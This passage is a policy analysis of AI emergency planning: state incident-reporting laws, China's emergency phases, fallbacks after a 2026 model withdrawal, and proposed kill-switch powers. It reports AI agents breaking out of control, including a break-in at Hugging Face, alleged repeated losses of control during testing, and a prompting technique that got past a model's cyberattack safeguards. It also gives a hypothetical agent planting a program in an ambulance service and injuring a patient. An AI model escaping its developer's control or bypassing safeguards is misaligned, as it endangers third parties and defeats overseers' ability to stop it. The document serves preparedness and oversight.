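The definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which covers critical safety incidents that threaten life, because an event usually becomes a critical safety incident only after it has done harm. If an agent has broken into a hospital's systems and could injure patients within the hour, there may be no critical safety incident yet, and so no duty to warn anyone, unless the agent also deceived its developer. This looks like an oversight, and the legislature could fix it by adding incidents that are likely to cause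 injury to the definition.

The first big test of S.B. 53 was the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law's deception category comes closest to covering it, but breaking into another company's computers is not in itself deception of the developer.

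OpenAI also asked that S.B. 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It made the request a month after the break-in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company in that position has reputational reasons to ask for rules, but the request makes it harder to argue that developers could not tolerate a wider definition.

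In November California sued OpenAI under its general law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. If the figure is right, it strongly supports requiring reports of near misses, because the state apparently learned of these events by investigating.

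Under a wider definition, if five companies each had 80 such events in a year, the Office of Emergency Services would receive 400 reports, and someone would have to pick out the serious ones. Most would be about tests in which nothing outside the company was at risk. A sensible compromise would be to require a prompt report whenever an agent reaches a computer outside the company, and a quarterly list of the other events.

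### The first year

A year after the law passed, its supporters were still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls S.B. 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. It says the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on government bodies to check. The study treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

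Some basic choices remained open in November 2026, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. The Carnegie study also concluded that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so some of the study's advice may influence the office's work.

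The study explains how to carry out the law but does not measure whether the law has made anyone safer. Outsiders will struggle to judge that because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymized. The public will therefore not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) noted. Secrecy encourages companies to be frank and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses, but a hospital choosing between two models would want to know if one had escaped its developer's control.

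### New York and Illinois

New York amended the RAISE Act soon after Governor Hochul signed it. The amendment replaced the whole text and became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

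| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
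| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California's ordinary deadline is five times as long as the other two, and it may also start later. It runs from "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* rules out that argument, because its 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same test.

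All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so the faster deadlines in New York and Illinois apply to the same small set of events. New York's original definition was broader, covering the theft or escape of weights, the unauthorized use of a model, and critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. It might well have included the Hugging Face break-in. Matching California spares companies from working with two definitions, but New York's original definition was better.

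New York's law asks for slightly more in the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic. But it has no whistleblower protections, and it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas California's drafters meant their law to apply beyond the state's borders, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

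New York and Illinois both require a large developer to give the state a main contact and two substitutes to answer officials' questions. This gives officials three people to try when a question is urgent, but none of the three needs authority to stop a model.

The Illinois audit is the most useful addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for carrying out its framework. No other provision in the three laws comes as close to checking who is in charge during an emergency.

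### China's four phases

China started from its general emergency law, which divides the handling of any disaster into four phases. *Prevention and preparedness* covers reducing the risk and writing plans. *Monitoring and early warning* is meant to catch an emergency as it begins. *Response and rescue* limits the harm, and *recovery and reconstruction* covers repairing the damage and learning from it. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security among the dangers to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases.

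The standards committee TC260 applied the four phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. China's existing AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, so a plan written under them might deal badly with an agent that copies itself, even if it handles a flood of banned text well.

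Zhang and colleagues argue that the safety policies of frontier developers could fill part of this gap, and they recommend that China make these policies compulsory. Such a policy sets capability thresholds, commits the company to test for them, and lists the protections the company will add when a model crosses one. The thresholds and planned protections belong to the prevention phase, and repeated testing provides early warning.

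The match is convincing for those two phases. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately focused on preventing emergencies, comparing their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They say much less about the response phase, where their measures are to fix the fault, restrict public and internal access to the model, and report. California and its imitators put the same kind of company policy into law, so their statutes are also strongest on prevention.

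Voluntary policies also depend on companies keeping them. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the framework they promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as an argument for binding rules.

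China got some practice with the response phase in early 2026, after its companies and local governments quickly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or production data, and regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The restrictions applied to the organizations using the agent, which is often the only practical approach when software is free to download.

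### What a usable plan would contain

Two months before Newsom signed S.B. 53, the research institute RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study of emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) applied ideas from emergency planning to three stages: detecting the loss of control, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. They found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently when tested. Containment might fail if a system had already gained control of significant resources.

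They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. They also recommended that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, write clear escalation procedures, and train on them regularly. This is sound advice, but a company can't wait for everyone to agree on a threshold before it writes a plan.

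The company should choose triggers that an engineer on the night shift can observe, such as an agent connecting to an address outside its permitted list, an agent using a password nobody gave it, someone copying the weight files, or monitoring software that stops reporting. Two levels would probably be enough. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits for a model's capabilities, and the same idea works for events. At yellow, the engineer pauses one group of agents and investigates. At red, the shift lead stops the model. False alarms at the yellow level are tolerable, since even 20 a year would take only 40 hours if each took two hours of testing.

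The plan should name, for every shift, a person who may stop the model without asking permission, and two deputies. Restarting it should require someone more senior. The rules differ because a mistaken stop during an internal test wastes some hours of work, while a mistaken restart may repeat the harm. Stopping a public service that hospitals depend on is a harder decision, so the plan should set out smaller steps to try first if time allows.

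The list of contacts has to include more than regulators. The company may need to reach its cloud providers at once, because they can cut off hardware that its own engineers no longer control. Zhang and colleagues also suggest including outside experts vetted in advance. Staff should have the list on paper, with telephone numbers, in case the agent can read or block the company's internal messages.

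Engineers are likely to destroy evidence by accident, because restarting a server is a natural first repair and can erase its memory. The plan should tell them to save the logs, the model version, the agent's instructions and every command it ran before attempting repairs, in storage that no agent can alter. The company will need these records to fill in even the short state form and to answer a subpoena.

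One cheap kind of drill is the *tabletop exercise*, in which staff talk through what they would do as someone reads out a scenario. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. They do not test whether these help AI companies, so the case for them rests on practice in other industries. A tabletop exercise also can't show whether the kill switch works, so the company should sometimes stop a real model in a test environment and time how long it takes.

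After an incident or a drill, the company should review what happened. Many software companies use a *blameless postmortem*, which looks for causes without punishing anyone, because people are more honest when their jobs are safe. Lawyers may object that an honest account will help anyone who sues the company. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but S.B. 53 has no such clause. Adding one to S.B. 53 would be a small change that might make the reports much better.

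### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that on Tuesday 2 March 2027 a company subject to all three state laws is testing an unreleased model overnight. Two hundred agents are working in a closed network, and 300 employees use the same model to write code.

- 2:10 a.m. Monitoring software flags a connection from the test network to an outside address. This is a yellow trigger, so the engineer on duty pauses the 200 agents.
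- 2:25 a.m. The traffic continues, because one agent had copied a program onto an outside server and the program is still running. This is a red trigger. The shift lead stops the model everywhere, including for the 300 employees, and cancels every password the agents could have reached.
- 2:40 a.m. A second engineer saves the logs and leaves the servers off.
- 3:05 a.m. The logs reveal that the server belongs to an ambulance dispatch service. The shift lead phones the service, whose dispatchers change to radio and paper maps, and then calls the police. Nobody is known to be hurt, so the company may have no legal duty to tell anyone yet. The plan tells staff to call anyway.
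- 4:30 a.m. Using the company's logs, the dispatch service's technicians find the program and remove it.
- 5:30 a.m. The service calls back. At 2:50 the program sent an ambulance to the wrong address, and the delay injured a patient.

The company now has good reason to believe that its loss of control caused bodily injury, so this is a critical safety incident. It must report to New York and Illinois by 5:30 a.m. on Friday 5 March, and to California by 17 March. If the program were still running and endangering other patients, the 24-hour deadline would also apply, expiring at 5:30 a.m. on Wednesday. The simplest course is to send all three states a short report that morning and amend it later, which all three laws allow.

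Over the next week, the company would hold its postmortem, and a senior executive would decide whether to restart the model and under what restrictions. A month later, the night shift could replay the incident as a drill with the first person on the contact list unavailable.

The plan did not prevent the patient's injury, because the program was already on the dispatch service's server when the alarm came. But the plan did get the dispatchers onto their radios within an hour. If the ambulance had reached the patient in time, the company might not have had to report the incident to any state, even though a program planted by its agent had been running inside an emergency service for more than two hours.

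### Whether required plans become paperwork

It is easier for a legislature to require a plan than to ensure that the plan is good. The California State Assembly analysis of S.B. 53 acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The penalties may even encourage vagueness, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to stop a model within 15 minutes than a promise to "respond appropriately." S.B. 53 also lets a company weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the change and a justification.

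The fines are too small to change this calculation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

Published plans still have some value. Journalists and rival companies can compare them, and an obvious gap in a framework may embarrass the company into filling it. A company that described drills it never held would risk a penalty for a materially false statement. In California and Illinois, the law protects employees who manage these risks if they report violations. But these checks work only when the framework contains specific claims that someone could show to be false.

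Regulators differ in how much they can do about vague plans. New York's new office can write rules, which could define "in detail" for incident response to include named decision-makers and a yearly drill. Illinois's auditors could ask for the records of the last exercise. In California, S.B. 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that recognize equivalent federal reporting standards, but gives it no general power to set the contents of a framework, so a drill requirement there would probably need a new statute.

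Required drills can become a formality too, if a company runs the same easy scenario every year and grades itself. Nuclear regulators guard against this by grading the exercises themselves. State AI offices may lack the staff for that at first, but they could start by calling a developer's listed contact at three in the morning, asking for the person who can stop the model, and recording how long it takes to reach them. Developers could also report how many minutes passed between the alarm and the stop in their latest drill, and an auditor could check that figure against the logs.

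## 2025 to mid-2026: backups for services that depend on AI

When a developer stops a model, organizations that relied on it need another way to do the work. They can switch to a different AI system, return to an earlier version of the model, or have people do the work with simpler software. In June 2026, many of Anthropic's customers faced this choice without warning after a US government order led the company to withdraw its two newest models for more than 18 days.

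### Three kinds of backup

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to sort 3,000 patient messages a day by urgency. If the group has already connected its software to another company's model and tested it, the software can switch in seconds. Keeping the second model ready costs little in fees, since AI companies mostly charge by use. Staff time costs more, because instructions written for one model may work badly in another, and staff have to retest them whenever either model changes. A group that starts looking for a second supplier on the day of the shutdown also needs a contract and a privacy review, which could easily take weeks.

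For some kinds of work, the replacement may be nearly as good. OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with a panel of three cheaper models on 100 research tasks. The panel came within one percentage point of Fable 5, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. OpenRouter had an interest in the result because it runs the tool that combines the models. Research tasks are also not much like patient messages.

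The simplest backup is an earlier version of the same model. An engineer can often switch to it in minutes by changing the model's name in the software's settings, and the hospital's instructions will probably still work. But the older model may share the fault that caused the shutdown, and it won't be available if the developer has stopped running it or loses its servers.

Having people take over protects against almost any fault in the AI, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a clerk can sort 30 messages an hour, 3,000 messages a day would take 100 hours, or 13 clerks working eight-hour shifts. Few hospitals have 13 clerks to spare. A simple program that looks for phrases such as "chest pain" could pick out perhaps 300 messages for clerks to read first, which would take them ten hours. The program would miss some urgent messages and the other 2,700 would pile up every day, so this might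 work for two days but not for two weeks. Staff who have practiced could start within the hour, but others may not know where to find the messages.

The hospital could reasonably use more than one of these. Clerks could handle the most urgent messages for the first few hours while engineers check that the second model works.

### When the backup makes the same mistake

Two products with different names may run on the same model, and the customer may not know it. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that larger companies don't always know when vendors turn on AI functions in their software. A hospital buying a second product as a backup should ask which model it runs on and in whose data centers. If both products rent computers at the same site, one fire can stop both. Even if only a small share of faults affect both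 systems, the backup loses most of its benefit, as with a nuclear plant's generators.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

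This matters for a common safety check, in which a hospital runs two models and asks a nurse to review any case on which they disagree. If the models give the same answer in 60% of the cases they both get wrong, the nurse would see only the other 40%.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are now old, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

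*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such figures depend on what one counts as independence, since two models may both fail on a hard question simply because it is hard. That is a fair point about the cause, but the hospital's backup still fails if both models misread the same difficult message. The paper's more useful point for the hospital is that the figures also depend on which models and questions one includes. A hospital should therefore test a possible backup on its own messages instead of trusting a general score.

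The hospital may well find a suitable second model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases. The hospital could choose its second model partly for how rarely it repeats the first one's mistakes, even if it is slightly less accurate overall. However, all these studies concern wrong answers, so they can't be used to estimate how likely two companies' agents are to get out of control for the same reason.

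### Continuity duties in European finance and in Montana

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, trading firms and most other financial companies to prepare for losing a technology supplier. DORA doesn't single out AI, but it covers outside technology services, which would normally include a model that a bank reaches over the internet.

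Under DORA, a bank must have continuity plans and test them at least once a year, and the tests must include switching from its main systems to its backups. The smallest firms have lighter duties. If an outside service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs an *exit strategy*, which identifies alternatives and sets out how to move the work to them without disrupting customers. Before signing a contract for such a service, the bank must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves.

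These rules suit cases where a supplier goes bankrupt slowly or raises its prices. The transition period would not have helped a European bank using Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic could not lawfully keep serving it. The yearly switching test is closer to that situation. A bank could make the test more realistic by turning off its AI for an afternoon without warning staff.

European regulators can also designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system and supervise them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. That choice made sense for ordinary computing failures, but it leaves OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide whether their models keep running, outside this direct supervision.

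Montana came close to a more specific rule. In January 2025 a state senator, Daniel Zolnikov, introduced a "right to compute" bill to limit how far the state can restrict private computing. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) also set out duties for anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure. The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), omits most of these duties.

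| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The user must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No such duty |
| Disruption | The user must consider it, as appropriate, when shutting the AI down | No such duty |
| Human fallback | The user needs a fallback and a redundancy plan for running the facility without the AI | No such duty |
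| Policy | The user must put it into practice, review it every year and test it | The user must develop a "reasonable" policy after deploying the AI |
| AI covered | Any AI system controlling the facility | Only systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", with many exceptions |

The original text of Montana's bill would have required a way for a waterworks to keep running without its AI, which the EU's AI Act does not require. Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed this requirement, according to the Montana Legislature, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* described the change as a softening. That seems too mild, since a utility can now comply with a document that never mentions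 switching the AI off.

Utilities must consider a recognized framework when writing the policy, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework recommends having ways to deactivate a failing system, so a careful utility will plan for deactivation anyway. But utilities only have to consider the guidance, and the act sets no deadline for writing the policy and contains no penalty. It also doesn't define "consequential decision". A utility could argue that a program that adjusts a valve performs a "narrow procedural task", which is one of the exceptions.

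The amendment may also make a later shutdown rule harder to defend. Under the act, state and local restrictions on computing must serve a compelling government interest. The introduced bill listed one such interest as ensuring that people can shut down an AI-controlled facility and return it to human control. The enacted version replaces this with ensuring that the facility develops a policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still argue that a shutdown rule serves a compelling interest.

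### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

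The resulting export-control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred access by foreigners, even those inside the United States and the company's own employees, and gave no details of the danger. Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic 's inability to check nationality led to one, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

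The cutoff took hours to take effect. The software developer Simon Willison had a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. His published log shows the model's last answer at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time (Willison, 2026). At 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, an error message recommended an older model, Opus 4.8. One user's log can't show how much of that time was spent on legal advice and how much on engineering.

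Both models became unavailable worldwide, including on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer that had set up access to Fable 5 through two clouds as a precaution lost it on both. Anthropic's other models kept running, so every customer had an earlier version to fall back on.

That fallback was convenient, but it is doubtful that it was safer. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If it is right, either the danger was too small to justify the order, or the backup that customers used in June had the same problem.

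#### What customers used instead

There is no good count of how many customers chose each replacement. The best public figures come from OpenRouter's traffic, which *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tallied weekly. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Z.ai's share rose from zero to 6.7%, helped by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company released four days after the order.

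*Quantitative Analysis* concluded that GLM had taken most of Anthropic's lost share, but its figures leave room for doubt. MiniMax, another Chinese company, was not subject to any export order, yet it lost 4.3 percentage points over the same weeks, more than Anthropic's 3.1. A strong new model at a tenth of Fable 5's price would have drawn customers anyway. Anthropic's traffic in late June was still higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Some developers did switch quickly: traffic to Z.ai's previous model jumped about fivefold within two days and then moved to the new one. A bank would take longer to switch than OpenRouter's customers, who find it unusually easy.

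#### What it cost

Measures of the cost are also poor. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives a forecast rather than a measured loss. It left its estimate of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion because most of the company's products ran on older models. Customers who moved had to spend time on testing and sometimes got lower quality. Those who chose GLM-5.2 also saved less than its price suggested, because it used about 42,000 tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5.

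#### The return, and its limits as a precedent

Service came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that access by foreign nationals no longer needed a license. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and later on the three clouds.

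Few people had predicted how long the two sides would take to reconcile. In mid-June the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that they would do so within 48 hours. FutureSearch's central estimate, made on 18 June, was 22 July. An organization planning a backup should therefore assume that it may have to rely on the backup for weeks, so the two clerks with a list of phrases would not be enough.

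A second American supplier would have given only partial protection, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A hospital in Toronto that used two American models could lose access to both because of decisions made in Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned at the time against relying too heavily on a small number of AI tools, according to UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.

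The episode is useful as evidence about emergency shutdowns mainly because it showed that a government letter can lead to a worldwide loss of access within one evening. Even so, four and a half hours would have been far too long if a model had been causing harm every minute. The order concerned who could use the models, so it did not test whether Anthropic could stop inference on every server. The episode also involved no runaway agent, stolen weights or model interfering with the shutdown.

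The models had also been available for only three days, so few organizations can have built anything important on them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be much harder, and the mild consequences in June are weak evidence that it would go well.

### Recovery after damage

Anthropic's customers had lost only a service. If a faulty system has also changed records, switching to a backup is not enough, because the backup will work from the damaged data.

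Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's appointments starts making errors on Monday morning, and staff stop it on Wednesday afternoon. The hospital backs up its records every midnight. The backups from Monday and Tuesday night contain the errors, so the last clean one is from Sunday night. Restoring it would also erase every correct change made since then.

Say there were 12,000 changes, of which the agent made 900. If the logs record who made each change, the hospital can restore Sunday's copy, reapply the 11,100 changes that staff made, and have staff check the agent's 900, which takes 30 hours at two minutes each. If the logs don't show which changes the agent made, staff have to check all 12,000, which takes 400 hours. Even with good logs, some of the staff's changes will be wrong, because a nurse may have moved one appointment to make room for another that the agent invented.

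The copies are useful only if the agent could not alter them. DORA sensibly requires a financial company restoring backups on its own systems to use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source, and to check and reconcile the data afterwards. The hospital also needs to check for effects outside its own systems, because the agent may have sent letters, placed orders or changed records at another organization, and restoring a database would not undo those actions.

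Engineers also need a version of the software they can trust. They can compare a digital fingerprint of the weight files with one recorded earlier to see whether anybody has tampered with them. A matching fingerprint doesn't help if the model had the fault from the beginning. An agent's instructions, stored notes and passwords need checking too, since a clean model may repeat the same mistake if it reads the previous model's notes.

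Restarting should be a separate decision, made by someone who was not responsible for the fault and who knows what the hospital is losing each day. The steps that followed the June withdrawal are a fair model. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, government researchers tested it, and a limited group got access before the public did. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

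There was no condition for restarting that everyone knew in advance. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypassed safeguard, and it has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft standard would score a bypass on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily someone could find it. Companies should not be the only ones to write such a standard. A shutdown order that stated what the company had to show before restarting would have let customers in June plan with less guesswork.

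### Who should prepare, and who should pay

Most of the preparation is work that only the organization using the model can do. It knows which patients can't wait, and nobody else can train its staff. DORA and Montana's act both place the duty on that organization, which seems right for the fallback itself.

The user still depends on facts that only the developer has, such as when a fault began and whether the previous version shares it. Developers should have to tell customers these facts immediately, and to keep a previous version running for a fixed period after each release. H.R. 9917, the kill-switch bill in the US House, at least recognizes the need to move dependent operations to a backup. Cloud companies, whose job is narrower, should tell customers whether two services share a site and make sure their automatic restarts don't bring back a model the developer has stopped.

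Contracts will determine who pays much of the cost, but not reliably. Bhargava told TechTarget that liability is hard to assign when a customer has adapted a vendor's model with its own data, because someone has to show what caused the harm. She also said that some states reject a company's defense that it did not control the model. Contracts often excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from performing, so a customer who lost access to Fable 5 in June may have had no claim against anyone.

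Making developers pay for every customer's fallback would be simple, but customers would then have less reason to prepare, and prices would rise even for people who use the model to plan holidays. If users pay the whole cost, small clinics and rural waterworks will probably go without a fallback, so public money for those few services would be a reasonable exception. There is also a good case for the government to pay essential services' extra staffing costs when it orders a shutdown, whether or not the order later proves justified. At $30 an hour, the 100 hours a day of message sorting would cost $54,000 over 18 days. An official who knew that the money was available would have one less reason to delay the order.

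## Summer 2026: bills that let a government order a shutdown

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law to make two AI models unavailable. That summer, legislators in London and Washington proposed laws that would let a minister or cabinet secretary order a shutdown directly. The proposals differ on what has to go wrong before a shutdown can be ordered, and only the British one would have required drills.

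### Britain's "last-resort" clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as power and water. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed adding a shutdown power to the bill. Eleven other members from three parties, including one independent, had signed the proposal by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

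New Clause 12, printed in full in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down a data center, or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of a protected computer system, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

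The regulations would also have had to require data-center operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel open to the minister, and hold "regular emergency exercises" to ensure that they could receive an order safely and carry it out. After a shutdown, operators would not have been allowed to restart until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

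These exercises are the best part of the clause. In a cheap drill, an official could send a coded message at night, and the operator would check that it is genuine, switch off a group of test servers, and report how long this took. Checking the message matters because a forged order would be an easy way to shut down a data center. But the clause did not specify how often operators should practice, who would grade them, or whether anyone had to switch anything off. US nuclear plants must exercise their plans every two years, and the British regulations would have needed an equally definite requirement.

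The clause also had a serious gap because it covered an AI system only if the data center made it available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A model still in training or testing usually meets neither condition. Computer Weekly reported that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the amendment would help if somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. Under the wording in Hansard, it probably would not have helped unless the developer had already released the system.

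Operators who neglected the equipment or the exercises would have committed an offense, and the minister could then have closed their premises or turned off their systems. But the clause did not make ignoring a shutdown order a separate offense. An operator who had installed the equipment and held the exercises but refused to shut down might have broken no rule, unless the regulations added one. If the minister used the enforcement powers, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

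The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, cited the four-day-old American decision on Fable 5 as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers. Members rejected all three amendments they voted on, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They did not vote on Sobel's amendment, and the bill passed without it.

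Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords in September and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected it on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

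The government's argument is good for a model on servers in Virginia, which could attack a British hospital even if British data centers were shut down. It is weaker for an attack from servers in Britain, where a shutdown would at least force the attacker to move. The argument also doesn't apply to the exercises, which would have been useful preparation for any emergency at a data center.

On 19 October the government proposed an AI amendment of its own to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere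 in the world. In late October the bill was still before Parliament, and the government had shown no sign of accepting a kill switch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face reported a breach. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had caused the breach, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

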